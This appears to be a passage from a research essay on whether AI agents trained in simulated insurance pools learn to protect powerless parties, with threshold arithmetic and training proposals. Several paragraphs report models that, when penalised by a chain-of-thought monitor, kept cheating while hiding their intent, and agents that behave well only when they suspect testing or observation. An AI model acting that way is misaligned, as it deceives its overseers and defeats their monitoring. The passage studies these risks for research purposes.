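The narrow rule earns more when f, the share of parties who are never powerful, is above 2e/(1 + e), where e is the share of parties the agent misjudges. An agent that misjudges 20% of the parties it meets does better with the broad rule unless more than a third of them are never powerful. That threshold falls to 9.5% if the agent misjudges 5%, and to 2% if it misjudges 1%, so the reward for treating everyone alike disappears as the agent's judgment improves.

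If f is zero, the broad rule does at least as well as the narrow one, because an agent that never refuses help cannot refuse it by mistake. This kind of training therefore favours the broad rule when powerless parties are rare or hard to recognise, and the narrow rule when they are common and easy to recognise. An agent might learn to protect all the weak in a pool without scripts, then unlearn this after meeting enough scripts.

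An agent can learn norms from sources other than rewards. Anagnou and Salge point out that a regularity in AI agents' behavior may come from norms that people maintained in other settings and that the models picked up in training. Human writing contains many appeals to protect the weak because they are weak, including children, animals and people with severe disabilities. A language model could therefore start with something like the broad rule, even if it has never needed insurance. Long training to succeed selfishly in an insurance pool might then narrow that rule.

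Developers who wanted the agent to learn the broad rule would have to include cases in training where the two rules disagree. They could reward an agent for leaving hours to a script even when the records proved that the script would never be strong. The results on neutral labels suggest that they should also vary the wording, so that the agent doesn't just learn to respond to "weak" or "vulnerable". They would also need to keep some kinds of recipient out of training for testing, since success with scripts would not show that the agent had learned to protect animals.

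Penalties for neglecting the powerless could backfire. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions. In later work, models that learned to hide cheating on some tasks also hid it on new ones. A similar penalty might teach an agent to protect the script only when someone could see its actions.

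Removing the agents' ability to reward and punish one another, as Anagnou and Salge's definition suggests, could help to detect whether they have internalised a norm. People often keep following a norm after enforcement ends because they have internalised it. To test whether an agent has learned the broad rule of protecting the weak, researchers would also have to convince it that the recipient will never be strong and that no monitor is watching. That is difficult with models that often suspect they are being tested, and an agent that behaved well because of that suspicion would look just like one that had learned to protect the weak.
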